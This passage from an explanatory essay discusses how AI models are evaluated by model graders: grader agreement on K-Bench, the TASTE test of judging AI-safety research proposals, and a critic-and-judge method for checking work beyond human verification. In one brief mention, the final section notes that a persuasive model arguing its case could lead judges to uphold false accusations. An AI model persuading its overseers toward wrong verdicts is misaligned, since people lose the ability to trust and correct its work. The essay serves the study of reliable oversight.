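The graders ranked the nine models in almost the same order. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and 0 when there is no overall agreement, was 0.955. But the models' average scores ranged from about 8 to below 4, and it's easy to agree on the order of models that far apart. The graders disagreed about which of the top two was better.

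The graders also disagreed about whether any of the models was good enough. On average, Qwen3.8-Max rated two models' work acceptable and GPT-5.6-Sol rated no model's work acceptable. No human scored any of the attempts, so we can't tell which grader is closest to a scientist's standard. The graders differed most on scientific accuracy, by 1.47 points on average, and least on communication, by 0.59. This is probably because a grader can judge clarity from the text but needs to know the science to judge accuracy.

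Adding graders helps only if they make different mistakes. If three graders are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 80 percent. In K-Bench, the majority verdict mostly reflected the two lenient graders. GPT-5.6-Sol was the one that rejected the attempt in 311 of the 335 cases where two graders accepted and one rejected. It may have been too strict or may have detected errors that the others missed.

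Brueckner and colleagues point out that HealthBench's absolute scores have better support because experts wrote criteria for each conversation. Checking whether an answer mentions a repeat test leaves a grader less room to apply its own standards than judging whether a scientist would accept a data analysis.

### Judging research ideas

A research proposal is harder to grade because its value depends on results that nobody has yet. TASTE tests whether models can predict experienced researchers' preferences among proposals for AI safety research. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and asked ten researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

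At first, the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues outside their pair only 53 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. Among revised scores that a researcher was highly confident in, agreement was 68 percent. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgements that scored the two proposals at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the official answer 77 percent of the time.

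The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60 percent right, and no other model did clearly better than chance. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on that score is about 10 points either way, so even Fable 5 may have been only slightly better than guessing. Chance doesn't easily explain the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers, but the results are less certain than the number of pairs suggests because some proposals appear in several pairs.

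The lowest score was about 41 percent. All of these models are strong at mathematics and programming, so this kind of judgement doesn't seem to come automatically with those skills. Longer reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48 percent at low effort and 60 percent at the highest setting. Of the five models that Baig and colleagues tested at different levels of effort, only Fable 5 improved both at comparing two proposals and at scoring them one at a time.

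Some of the models' failures look fixable. Each proposal answered a question, and the models concentrated on how well it did so, although the instructions told graders not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* also objected that the test gave too few resources for a considered opinion.

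The human figure also needs care. It applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected partly because a researcher felt sure about them, and the researchers barely agreed with each other on ordinary pairs. Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions and traced 17 percent of disagreements to misread proposals, 23 percent to different expectations about how AI systems behave, and 21 percent to different views of what matters in research. Discussion can correct a misreading, but it may not settle the other two kinds of disagreement.

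TASTE also measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which projects will succeed. Baig and colleagues note that other tests compare models' judgements with citation counts or experimental results, but much safety research concerns future systems that nobody can yet experiment on.

### Work that people can't check unaided

Experts could at least read the proposals in TASTE, but Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, consider what to do when models produce work that people can no longer check as a whole. Their idea is that checking one alleged error is often much easier than checking the whole work. A mathematician who can't verify a 50-page proof may still be able to tell whether a particular counterexample refutes the lemma on page 12.

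In their method, one model writes a question and its own answer. The other models look for faults in both, and the question is dropped if a fault is established. A second model then answers the question, and the first either accepts the answer or points to a specific error. A panel of other models rules on whether the error is real, and if the panel isn't unanimous, people decide. An answer counts as correct unless it is shown to contain an error or a gap that makes it impossible to check.

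The results go into a formula much like Arena's:

$$P(\text{the answer survives}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta - \alpha - \delta)}}$$

$\beta$ is the answering model's strength, $\alpha$ is the other model's skill at writing hard questions and finding errors, and $\delta$ accounts for the difficulty of each question. Marro and colleagues tried this on mathematics with eight models. The rankings were stable, correlated well with those from ordinary benchmarks, and stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the human judges. These results are encouraging, but people could still check the ordinary benchmarks, so agreement with them can't show that the method would work on harder material.

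The method assumes that at least one critic can find each important error. Seven critics check each question's reference answer. If each had an independent 50 percent chance of spotting an error, all seven would miss it less than 1 percent of the time. But models learn from much of the same text, so they may miss the same errors. If 10 percent of errors were invisible to all of them, at least 10 percent would get through no matter how many critics took part. The method also can't include a question that its author can't answer, so it can't test for abilities that none of the models has.

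Marro and colleagues also require judges who never uphold a false accusation. This condition is hard to meet when a persuasive model argues the case, and it matters more as the work gets harder to follow. In mathematics, people can avoid some of the difficulty by asking for a formal proof that a computer can check, but they still have to make sure the formal statement means what they intended.

The largest assumption is that bad work contains an error somebody can point to. This is often true in mathematics and programming, and partly true in medicine, where a critic can point out that an answer omits the repeat test and a doctor can confirm that this matters. Marro and colleagues accept that the assumption fails for subjective judgements. A dull research proposal or a cold letter of condolence may contain nothing that a critic could disprove.
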